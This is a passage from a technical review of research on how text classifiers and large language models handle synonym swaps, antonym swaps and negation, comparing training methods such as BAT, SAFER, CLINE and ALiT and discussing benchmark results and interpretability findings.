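Models trained with SAFER resist synonym attacks much better than those trained with BAT. With BERT, the synonym attack succeeded on 10.6% of MultiNLI inputs after training with SAFER and 25.7% after training with BAT. On Quora, the figures were 4.8% and 15.7%. Even A2T, the milder method, did slightly better than BAT, with attack success rates of 21.7% on MultiNLI and 14.7% on Quora.

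Which method is preferable depends on the mix of edits that a classifier will face. Let *ψ* be the share of attacks that use antonyms. On MultiNLI, BAT and SAFER would suffer equally many successful attacks when

34.3*ψ* + 25.7(1 − *ψ*) = 63.3*ψ* + 10.6(1 − *ψ*)

This gives a *ψ* of about 0.34. BAT does better if more than about a third of the attacks use antonyms, and SAFER does better otherwise. On Quora, the crossover is at about a quarter. These figures count every reported success as a real error.

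Training length may also account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues trained BAT for two or three epochs and SAFER for 15.

#### The representation plots

Chen and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's representations and found that, after BAT, the synonym edits stayed near the originals while the antonym edits moved away. They conclude that BAT corrects the misalignment between the distance separating representations and the difference in meaning.

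The plots confirm only that training moved antonym edits away, which the loss directly rewards. They don't separate swaps that changed the correct label from swaps that didn't. If BAT had aligned distance with the correct label, only the swaps that changed it should have moved far away. Sorting the plotted points by human labels would show whether this happened.

### Antonyms or meaning

The main objection to BAT is that it pushes away every antonym edit, whether or not the edit changes the label, because the loss for these edits contains neither the old label nor the new one. In the example about going out because "the weather is great", changing "great" to "bad" leaves the label as entailment, but BAT would still train the classifier to treat the edited pair as different. Chen and colleagues excluded neutral and non-duplicate pairs from the attack but don't mention excluding them from the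 training. If the training included these pairs, many of its antonym edits probably left the label unchanged.

The attack then takes its antonyms from WordNet, the same dictionary used in training, so a classifier could become more resistant by learning to detect typical WordNet replacements instead of comparing the meanings of the two sentences. "Sameness", for example, is rare in ordinary questions but would appear in training whenever the program replaced "difference". Bad grammar is a less useful cue because the classifier has to distinguish antonym edits from synonym edits, which also contain it ("employer are still driving").

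Invalid swaps alone probably don't explain the improvement. Suppose again that 20% of the swaps don't change the correct label and that ordinary BERT keeps its prediction on 90% of those. They would contribute 18 percentage points to the attack's success rate of 57.5%. Even if BAT made BERT change its prediction on all of them, the rate would fall by only 18 points, but it fell by 23. If 40% of the swaps were invalid, however, they could account for the entire fall. A classifier that changed its prediction for every antonym would also get many valid swaps right, at least on Quora, where changing the prediction is enough to make it correct. On NLI, it could switch to the wrong new label, an error that the attack's success rate doesn't include.

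Three tests would help separate the two explanations:

- **Swaps that keep the label.** A classifier that compares meanings should keep its prediction on antonym swaps that people have judged harmless. One that detects antonyms would change it.
- **Other edits that change the label.** If BAT improves a classifier's grasp of meaning, it should also help with edits that people write, or with names and numbers, none of which need involve a WordNet antonym.
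- **Matching swaps in both sentences.** If "sameness" replaces "difference" in both questions about analog and digital systems, they are duplicates again. An antonym detector would still tend to reject them.

The third test would take the least effort, since it needs little human labelling. It would work best on pairs where both sentences contain the word being replaced, because replacing it in both usually keeps their relation the same.

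Chen and colleagues report none of these tests for BAT. Their negation attack would have been a version of the second test, but they give its results only for SAFER. The swap tool in TextFlint would be a weaker check, because it also takes its antonyms from WordNet.

### Testing with edits from another source

#### CLINE

The earlier method CLINE comes close to the second test, because it is trained on edits made with WordNet and tested on edits made by people. Wang and colleagues developed it after finding that FreeLB made classifiers slightly worse at recognising edits that change the label.

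CLINE trains the model before it learns a specific task. Wang and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pre-training for 30,000 steps on books and Wikipedia, making two altered versions of each text. One replaces about 40% of the words with synonyms, more general terms or other forms of the same word. The other replaces about 20% with antonyms or random words. The model learns to fill in hidden words, as in its original pre-training, and to detect replaced words. It also learns to represent the first version as closer to the original than the second is.

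For this last task, let *s*₊ be the similarity between the representations of the original and the synonym version, and *s*₋ the similarity between those of the original and the antonym version. The loss is

−log[*e*^*s*₊ / (*e*^*s*₊ + *e*^*s*₋)]

The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two similarities are equal, and falls to about 0.13 when *s*₊ is higher by 2. No task label exists at this stage, so an antonym that changes the meaning but not the label does less harm than in BAT. Later, during fine-tuning, the classifier learns which changes matter to the task.

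Wang and colleagues tested the result on four of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues collected. In PERSPECTRUM, the model must decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and in BoolQ, it must answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Consistency again requires the model to get every example in a set right.

| Dataset | Original examples: RoBERTa, CLINE | Edited examples: RoBERTa, CLINE | Consistency: RoBERTa, CLINE |
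|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.6%, 94.5% | 93.0%, 93.9% | 87.1%, 88.5% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 80.6%, 81.6% | 78.8%, 80.2% | 65.0%, 72.2% |
| BoolQ | 69.6%, 73.9% | 60.6%, 63.9% | 43.9%, 47.8% |
| SNLI | 90.8%, 91.3% | 75.2%, 76.0% | 67.8%, 69.2% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on the edited examples and by about as much on the original ones. CLINE may therefore have made RoBERTa slightly better in general without making it especially sensitive to changes of meaning. The best evidence for greater sensitivity comes from PERSPECTRUM, where consistency rose by seven points while accuracy on each kind of example rose by only about one.

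A control experiment suggests that the altered texts produced most of these gains. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with randomly chosen sentences, consistency was 65.9% on PERSPECTRUM and 44.5% on BoolQ, only slightly better than plain RoBERTa. But the altered texts mixed antonyms with random words, so it isn't clear how much the antonyms contributed. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate by its score on the contrast sets and didn't report how much results varied between runs, which makes the smaller gains uncertain.

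CLINE was 0.3 to 0.8 points more accurate than RoBERTa on four sets of TextFooler examples, which test synonym swaps. So a model can improve a little on both synonym and antonym examples at once, though these gains are far smaller than BAT's improvements against its own attacks.

Wang and colleagues also measured the misalignment that Chen and colleagues only plotted. They took 9,626 sentences from film reviews, made one version of each with a synonym and one with an antonym, and checked which version's representation was closer to the original's. When representations were averaged over the words in each sentence, the synonym version was closer only 45.2% of the time for BERT and 42.5% for RoBERTa, even at each model's best layer. Random guessing would score 50%. This is direct evidence of misalignment in models without any synonym training.

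After CLINE training, BERT's figure rose to 59.2%, but RoBERTa's barely changed, at 42.8%. A second measure, which compares the sentences word by word, gave 66.8% for BERT and 49.4% for RoBERTa. Yet the improvements on the contrast sets came from the RoBERTa version. A classifier may therefore not need large changes in these distances to handle edits better.

#### Handwritten digits

An image experiment gives a less encouraging result. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small network on MNIST digits with both fickle and obstinate examples. They made 500 obstinate training images with Tramèr and colleagues' program and tested the network on 100 hand-edited ones. Ten people labelled the training images, and the most common answer for each image became its label. In a separate comparison, they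 used the program's labels instead.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Fickle examples | Obstinate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then obstinate with program labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary, then obstinate with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Fickle | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Fickle, then obstinate with program labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
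| Fickle, then obstinate with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both together with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of examples together worked better than training on one after the other. Sequential training made the network lose much of its earlier resistance to fickle examples. This supports combining the two kinds, as BAT does. But no method beat the ordinary network on the handmade obstinate images. Training on obstinate examples repaired only part of the damage from fickle training.

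BAT, by contrast, greatly reduced obstinate errors compared with ordinary training. One possible reason is that its training and test edits came from the same source, unlike those of Rauter and colleagues. But the tasks are very different, and 500 training images and 100 test images are small samples. The results also fluctuated during training. At one point, the network trained on both kinds of example scored 87% on fickle examples and 76% on obstinate ones.

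The program's labels reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on unedited digits to 7.9%. BAT can't fail in quite this way because it never assigns a label to an antonym edit, so it also never teaches the classifier the new label.

### Training with the new label

A penalty such as BAT's is unnecessary when the correct label of each edited example is known. The classifier can then train on these examples as it would on any others, whether the edit turns an entailment into a contradiction or leaves the label unchanged.

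Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on texts that crowd workers had rewritten to fit a new label. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the rewritten ones, and vice versa. Those trained on both did well on both. The rewritten texts evidently have patterns of their own, since training on them alone didn't transfer to ordinary texts. So even when the labels are correct, it is best to test a classifier on edits that come from a different group of people or a different method than the edits it was trained on.

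Harel-Canada and colleagues automated the labelling. They call an edit "sibylvariant" if it changes the label in a predictable way, and their toolkit assigns the new label according to the task. They trained BERT on three topic and three sentiment datasets, with 10, 200 or 2,500 original examples per class. In 16 of these 18 settings, a method that changed labels gave the highest accuracy on ordinary test data.

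Antonym swaps contributed little to this success. The best methods joined two texts and gave the result a mixed label, such as 60% sport and 40% business. When the researchers tested 39 kinds of edit one at a time, antonym swaps were not among the ten most helpful.

They tested robustness only with attacks that are supposed to keep the label, so their results show whether learning from label changes makes a model more likely to change its prediction when it shouldn't. It didn't on the three topic datasets, where TextFooler's success rate fell, for example from 92% to 77% on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles. On the sentiment datasets, the rate fell from 86% to 56% on IMDB but rose from 48% to 61% on Yelp reviews and from 48% to 55% on Amazon reviews. Each figure comes from 100 inputs and a model with only 10 original training examples per class, so the smaller differences could easily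 be noise.

### Methods since 2024

*SemRoDe* (2024) trains language models to resist word substitutions by reducing the distance between the distribution of attacked texts' representations and that of ordinary texts. This resembles the half of BAT that pulls synonym edits closer. Nothing in the training pushes antonym edits away, so they might move closer too. It would be worth running the antonym attack on a model before and after this training.

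*Bhav-Net* (Sanghvi, 2025) works on single words instead of sentences. It learns one space in which synonyms are close together and another in which antonyms are, and uses both to distinguish synonyms from antonyms in several languages. This could help remove antonyms from the synonym lists used in robust training, or find opposites that WordNet doesn't list. It wouldn't show whether a swap changes the correct label, because that depends on the rest of the sentence and on the task.

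## Language models that answer prompts

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed set of labels. A large language model such as ChatGPT instead writes an answer to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. Two answers must count as the same prediction if they have the same meaning, even if the wording differs, as with "Madrid" and "It's Madrid". There may also be no single gold label, because an edited question may have many correct answers, or none, in which case the model should say that it can't answer.

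In an early experiment, reported in *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models*, Wang, Shi and Zhang hand-picked the most important words in several SQuAD questions. They replaced these words with substitutes that their search had found for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then put the new questions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each model kept its answer in four of the six published examples. ChatGPT refused to answer its other two questions, saying it didn't understand them.

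Six examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and most of the substitutes were nonsense. When "gib Logo" replaced the key words in a question about what sits on top of the Main Building at Notre Dame, both models still answered "Golden Dome", as a person might well have guessed. ChatGPT's two refusals were arguably the best replies to questions that made no sense, although no dataset would list them as gold labels.

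### When two answers count as the same

If a prompt asks for one of the three NLI labels, a program can compare the words. Longer answers have to be compared by meaning. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) turned each answer into an embedding and measured how similar the two embeddings were. After inspecting some examples, they set a threshold of 0.8 for similar answers and 0.4 for dissimilar ones.

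Embeddings are an awkward choice for antonym tests because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, which also caused trouble in PayPal's cache. If a model correctly changes its answer from "Revenue grew" to "Revenue fell", the program may still report a repetition.

NLI classifiers may do better. *LexFlip* (2026) tests measures of meaning on legal texts with small edits, such as antonyms, negations and replacing the French word for "must" with the word for "may". NLI applied in both directions, which checks whether each text entails the other, reacted best to these edits. But *LexFlip* acknowledges that NLI training data contain many contrasts of this kind, so the classifier may only have recognised a familiar form. The test also included no harmless paraphrases, so it can't show whether a measure reacts to a reversed meaning or to any edit at all.

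### Antonym tests

Few researchers have tested prompted models with antonyms. The largest test is part of the study by Cho and colleagues, who used metamorphic testing. This is a way of testing software when nobody knows the correct output for a given input, but somebody knows how the output should change when the input does. A metamorphic relation has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

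Here *R*ᵢ is a relation between two inputs and *R*ₒ is the relation that their outputs should have. The outputs should be equivalent if *x*₂ is *x*₁ with a synonym swapped in, and different if the new word is an antonym. The program raises an alarm whenever the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy *R*ₒ.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. Three of them require the output to change after an antonym swap. One applies to words in general, one to comparative words in a question, and one to the first adjective in a question. Of these three, they ran only the general one, along with 35 relations of other kinds.

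GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all released in 2024 or earlier, were tested on 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets. The datasets covered reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), NLI (SNLI), sentiment analysis (SST-2) and relation extraction (naming the relation between two things mentioned in a document). Hermes 2 also made the antonym swaps, so the edits didn't depend on WordNet and were usually grammatical.

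| Edit | Expected output | Tests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | Different | 18,131 | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 19,997 | 27% |
| Synonym swap | Equivalent | 24,175 | 19% |

The average over all 36 relations was 18%, so antonyms and negation caused more trouble than most edits.

#### What the 27% includes

The 27% isn't comparable with the success rates of Chen and colleagues, who counted only inputs that the model had first labelled correctly. Cho and colleagues also compared the original answers with the datasets' gold labels. In 22% of the antonym tests, the original answer was correct and the program raised an alarm. In another 41%, the original answer was correct and there was no alarm. Among inputs that the models first got right, the alarm rate was therefore 22/63, or about 35%. (With the alarms on wrong answers included, these figures imply an overall rate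 of 36%, so this part of the study must have counted alarms differently.)

Many of the swaps were probably invalid. For NLI and reading comprehension, Cho and colleagues edited the first text, the second text, or both, wherever possible, and they kept neutral NLI pairs. In reading comprehension, an antonym swap in a long passage often has nothing to do with the question.

Three of the researchers checked 967 alarms by hand, drawn evenly from the combinations of model, task and relation. About 38% were false, most often because the edit had changed the text too little or too much. If 38% of the antonym alarms were also false, the rate of real failures would be 0.27 × 0.62, or about 17%, but the share for antonyms alone could be quite different.

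Rerunning a test doesn't filter out invalid swaps. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Cho and colleagues repeated each failed test nine more times. Only 28% of the tests failed in all ten runs. Among the failed tests they had checked by hand, 21% of the real failures recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense for antonyms, because when a swap is invalid, a good model will rightly keep its answer on every run.

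#### Swapping "max" for "min"

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, and replaced the word that determines what the program should compute with its opposite, such as "max" with "min". A program that finds the maximum is wrong if the problem asks for the minimum, so there is rarely any doubt that the swap changes the correct answer. Only 54% of the models' answers took account of the change. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did so less often than the standard versions.

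The 46% rate of unchanged answers is much higher than the 27% reported by Cho and colleagues, even though the models were newer. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so the models were probably trained on many of them. Given an altered version of a famous problem, a model may write out the familiar solution or treat "min" as a misprint. Both causes differ from those proposed for fine-tuned classifiers, such as word overlap. Testing the same swap on 50 newly written problems would show how much of the effect depends on memorisation.

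Models detect reversals better when the task is to judge sentiment. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) used language models to reverse the sentiment of messages by changing key words, phrases, tone or emoji. Two versions of GPT-4 scored at least as well on the edited messages as on the originals, with scores of up to 0.98. The models that wrote the edits often exaggerated the new tone, which would have made the reversals easier to detect.

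*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that the language models of the time were almost at chance when asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. Diera and Scherp, however, successfully detected antonyms with probes inside Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different models and word lists, but a model may also encode a relation that it fails to use in its answers.

### Negation tests

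Researchers have measured negation much more thoroughly than antonym swaps. Both can reverse the meaning of a sentence with one word, but they differ in ways that affect the results:

- Negation adds one of a few very common words, while an antonym replaces one ordinary word with another.
- Negation usually rules out the old answer without supplying a new one. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" If "largest" becomes "smallest" in a question about planets, there is one new answer, and the model has to know it.
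- People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might take "not" for a mistake. A question about the smallest planet is perfectly normal.

A model's failure rate on negated questions is only a rough guide to its failure rate on antonym swaps. Negated questions are easier than antonym swaps because almost any change of answer is correct, but harder because they are strange.

#### The benchmark of October 2026

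In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 examples from six existing datasets. Two contain factual questions, two require reasoning about invented worlds or families of facts, and two ask about images. The researchers negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and checked that the results were grammatical and unambiguous. They then asked each model the original and negated questions separately.

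The table shows how often each model answered the original question correctly and, in those cases, how often it gave the same answer to the negated question.

| Model | Original question correct | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
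| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

The Llama and OLMo models can't process images, so their figures cover only four datasets. This puts them at a disadvantage, because most of the other models did better on the image questions. On those four datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer about 58% of the time.

Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025), which tested models on NLI in several languages, also found that larger models may handle negation better. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found the opposite pattern in earlier models. Larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on negated prompts, often treating them like the originals.

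When the models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The models were more likely to repeat an answer they had given with high confidence. Having learned that Madrid is the capital of Spain seems to make a model more likely to answer "Madrid" even when the prompt excludes it, though that fact should help the model avoid the error.

Models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often. For example, a model might tend to answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a given country, which is correct for nearly every country but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues found that models were much more likely to repeat their original answer after a question was negated if that answer was one they often gave to negated questions.

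#### Negation blindness

*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) uses "negation blindness" for cases in which a model answers a question correctly and gives the same answer to its negation. In the paper's example, the prompt includes an article about Jimi Hendrix. Mistral 7B correctly answers "Jimi Hendrix" when asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, and gives the same answer when asked who did not.

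Their measure, the BLD score, is

BLD = |*V*_pos ∩ *V*_neg| / |*Q*|

where *Q* is the set of all questions, *V*_pos contains those that the model answers correctly in their original form, and *V*_neg contains those for which it gives that same answer after negation.

The BLD score differs from Yoon and colleagues' rate, which divides by the number of questions the model first got right. A model that gets few questions right will have a low BLD score because it has few correct answers to repeat. From the table above, GPT-5.6 Luna would score roughly 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B 0.39 × 0.71, or 28%. The two look equally good on this measure, although Llama repeated a much larger share of its correct answers.

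Kim and colleagues test language models on yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and free answers. Negating the verb in a yes-or-no question can easily make the test unreliable, because someone who agrees that Beijing is the capital of China may answer "yes" to both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?" The researchers therefore negate the name instead and ask, in effect, whether somewhere other than Beijing is the capital.

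#### Training a model to drop the old answer

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word or word fragment before it converts the scores to probabilities. ALiT starts from the change that negation already causes in the model's logits and makes it larger:

target = logit(*x*) + *β* [logit(*x*_neg) − logit(*x*)]

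Here *x* is the original question and *x*_neg is the negated one. When *β* = 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. The training program searches for the smallest *β* of at least 1 for which some other answer beats the original answer by *α* times the original lead, where *α* is a fixed setting. A more confident original answer therefore requires a larger correction.

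Suppose the logits for "Madrid" and "Paris" are 10 and 6 for the original question, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. Negation moves both scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. With *α* = 0.5, "Paris" has to lead by 2, half of the original lead of 4 for "Madrid". This happens at *β* = 2, where "Madrid" scores 6 and "Paris" 8. The model then trains to match these target scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

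Like BAT, ALiT needs no new gold label for the edited text. BAT uses the same margin for every example, whereas ALiT adjusts it based on the model's confidence.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the factual datasets and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Unlikelihood training makes the old answer less probable, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, and DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another. "Variety" in the table is the share of answers that were not the most common answer of their type.

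| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

DPO looks best if the test only measures whether the answer changed, but nearly half of its new answers were of the wrong type. Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model a few stock answers. When the original answer was already the model's top answer, this training lowered the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19%. ALiT raised the rate, but only to 40%.

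ALiT also had little effect on the model's other abilities: its average score on four general benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. All the training and test questions used explicit negation, so it is unclear whether the model also became more sensitive to antonyms. The method could work with antonym pairs if someone first removes the swaps that don't change the correct answer.

### Whether the model misses the reversed word or overrides it

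A model may repeat its answer because it failed to register the changed word, or because it registered the word but something else in the network had a stronger effect on the answer. For explicit negation, the evidence favours the second explanation.

#### Sensitive but wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". They compared the logits of two possible endings, one correct for each sentence in the pair.

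A model counts as accurate on the negated sentence if the correct ending has the higher logit. It counts as sensitive if negation moves the gap between the two endings in the right direction, even if the wrong ending still has the higher logit. For example, if "bird" leads by 6 points before negation and by 1 after it, the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

The models were right on 92–97% of the ordinary sentences and 45–58% of the negated ones, but their sensitivity was 95–98%. This means that "not" nearly always shifted the models' output in the right direction, but about half the time the shift was too small to produce the right answer.

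Zhou and colleagues then looked for what was interfering with it. Attention carries information from one word's position to another. When the researchers switched off most of this transfer from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. They conclude that attention in these later layers promotes words that often occur with the topic, such as "bird" after "fly", whether or not the sentence contains a negation. They chose the best layer using the same sentences, so the gains are probably a little too high, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

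#### Other evidence from inside the models

Yoon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with questions. They found one part of Gemma 3 12B that attends to the words identifying the old answer, such as "Spain". Negating the question reduced its attention to those words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it didn't, so the response to "not" was present in the failures but weaker. When they doubled the effect of negation on a selected set of neurons, the model stopped repeating its old answer in about 41% of the cases that had failed.

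The two studies disagree about how a model reaches a new answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Yoon and colleagues found that the model suppresses the old answer and promotes a default answer of the same type, without a reliable check that the two differ. The first study used models without chat training to complete sentences, and the second used chat models to answer questions, which may explain some of the difference.

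*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several of the raw models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training largely fixed the problem. But the chat models in Yoon and colleagues' study still often failed despite post-training. Judging a given statement may be easier than thinking of an alternative answer.

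#### Reversals inside a word

All this evidence concerns separate negation words such as "not". Zhou and colleagues leave words like "unhappy" to future work. Such words are closer to an antonym swap because "unhappy" is both a negation and an antonym of "happy", as "uninstall" is of "install".

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compared negation by affixes (prefixes or suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless") with negation by single words ("not") and by phrases ("no longer"). They tested small models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 56.4% of the time when the negation was an affix, 60.5% when it was a single word and 67.5% when it was a phrase. RoBERTa also did worst on affixes, but BERT did not. Negation inside a word may therefore be somewhat harder for models, although the three groups of questions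 could differ in other ways.

The researchers then trained the models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. Training on affixes helped most on CondaQA, raising RoBERTa's accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% for single words. Tan and Blanco attribute the gains to learning about negation. But a RoBERTa control trained only on sentences without negation reached 63.9%, so about 10 of the 14 points may not have come from learning about negation. Affixes still helped most when each type had the same number of different words and examples, but for RoBERTa they beat single words by only 0.3 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, training on affixes raised accuracy by less than one point.

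#### What this implies for antonyms

Models could fail on antonym swaps in the same way they fail on negation, by processing the new word but giving more weight to a familiar answer. This would fit the programming test, where only the word "min" points away from a well-known solution. It would also fit the probing experiments that found antonym relations inside Llama 3.1 8B, but those experiments gave the model both words together, while a swapped prompt contains only the antonym.

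An antonym should be easier than negation in one respect. Zhou and colleagues' models had to infer that "not gas" suggests "solid", whereas a prompt that contains "solid" removes that step. But a rare antonym such as "sameness" may have a much weaker effect than "not", which is very common in the models' training data.

Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity measure could show whether an open model misses an antonym or processes it but still prefers the old ending. Researchers would need pairs of sentences that differ by one antonym, with a known correct ending for each. If the model shifts towards the new ending in nearly every pair but still prefers the old one, it has processed the antonym and overridden it. If it shifts in the right direction only about half the time, as it would by chance, it has missed the reversal.
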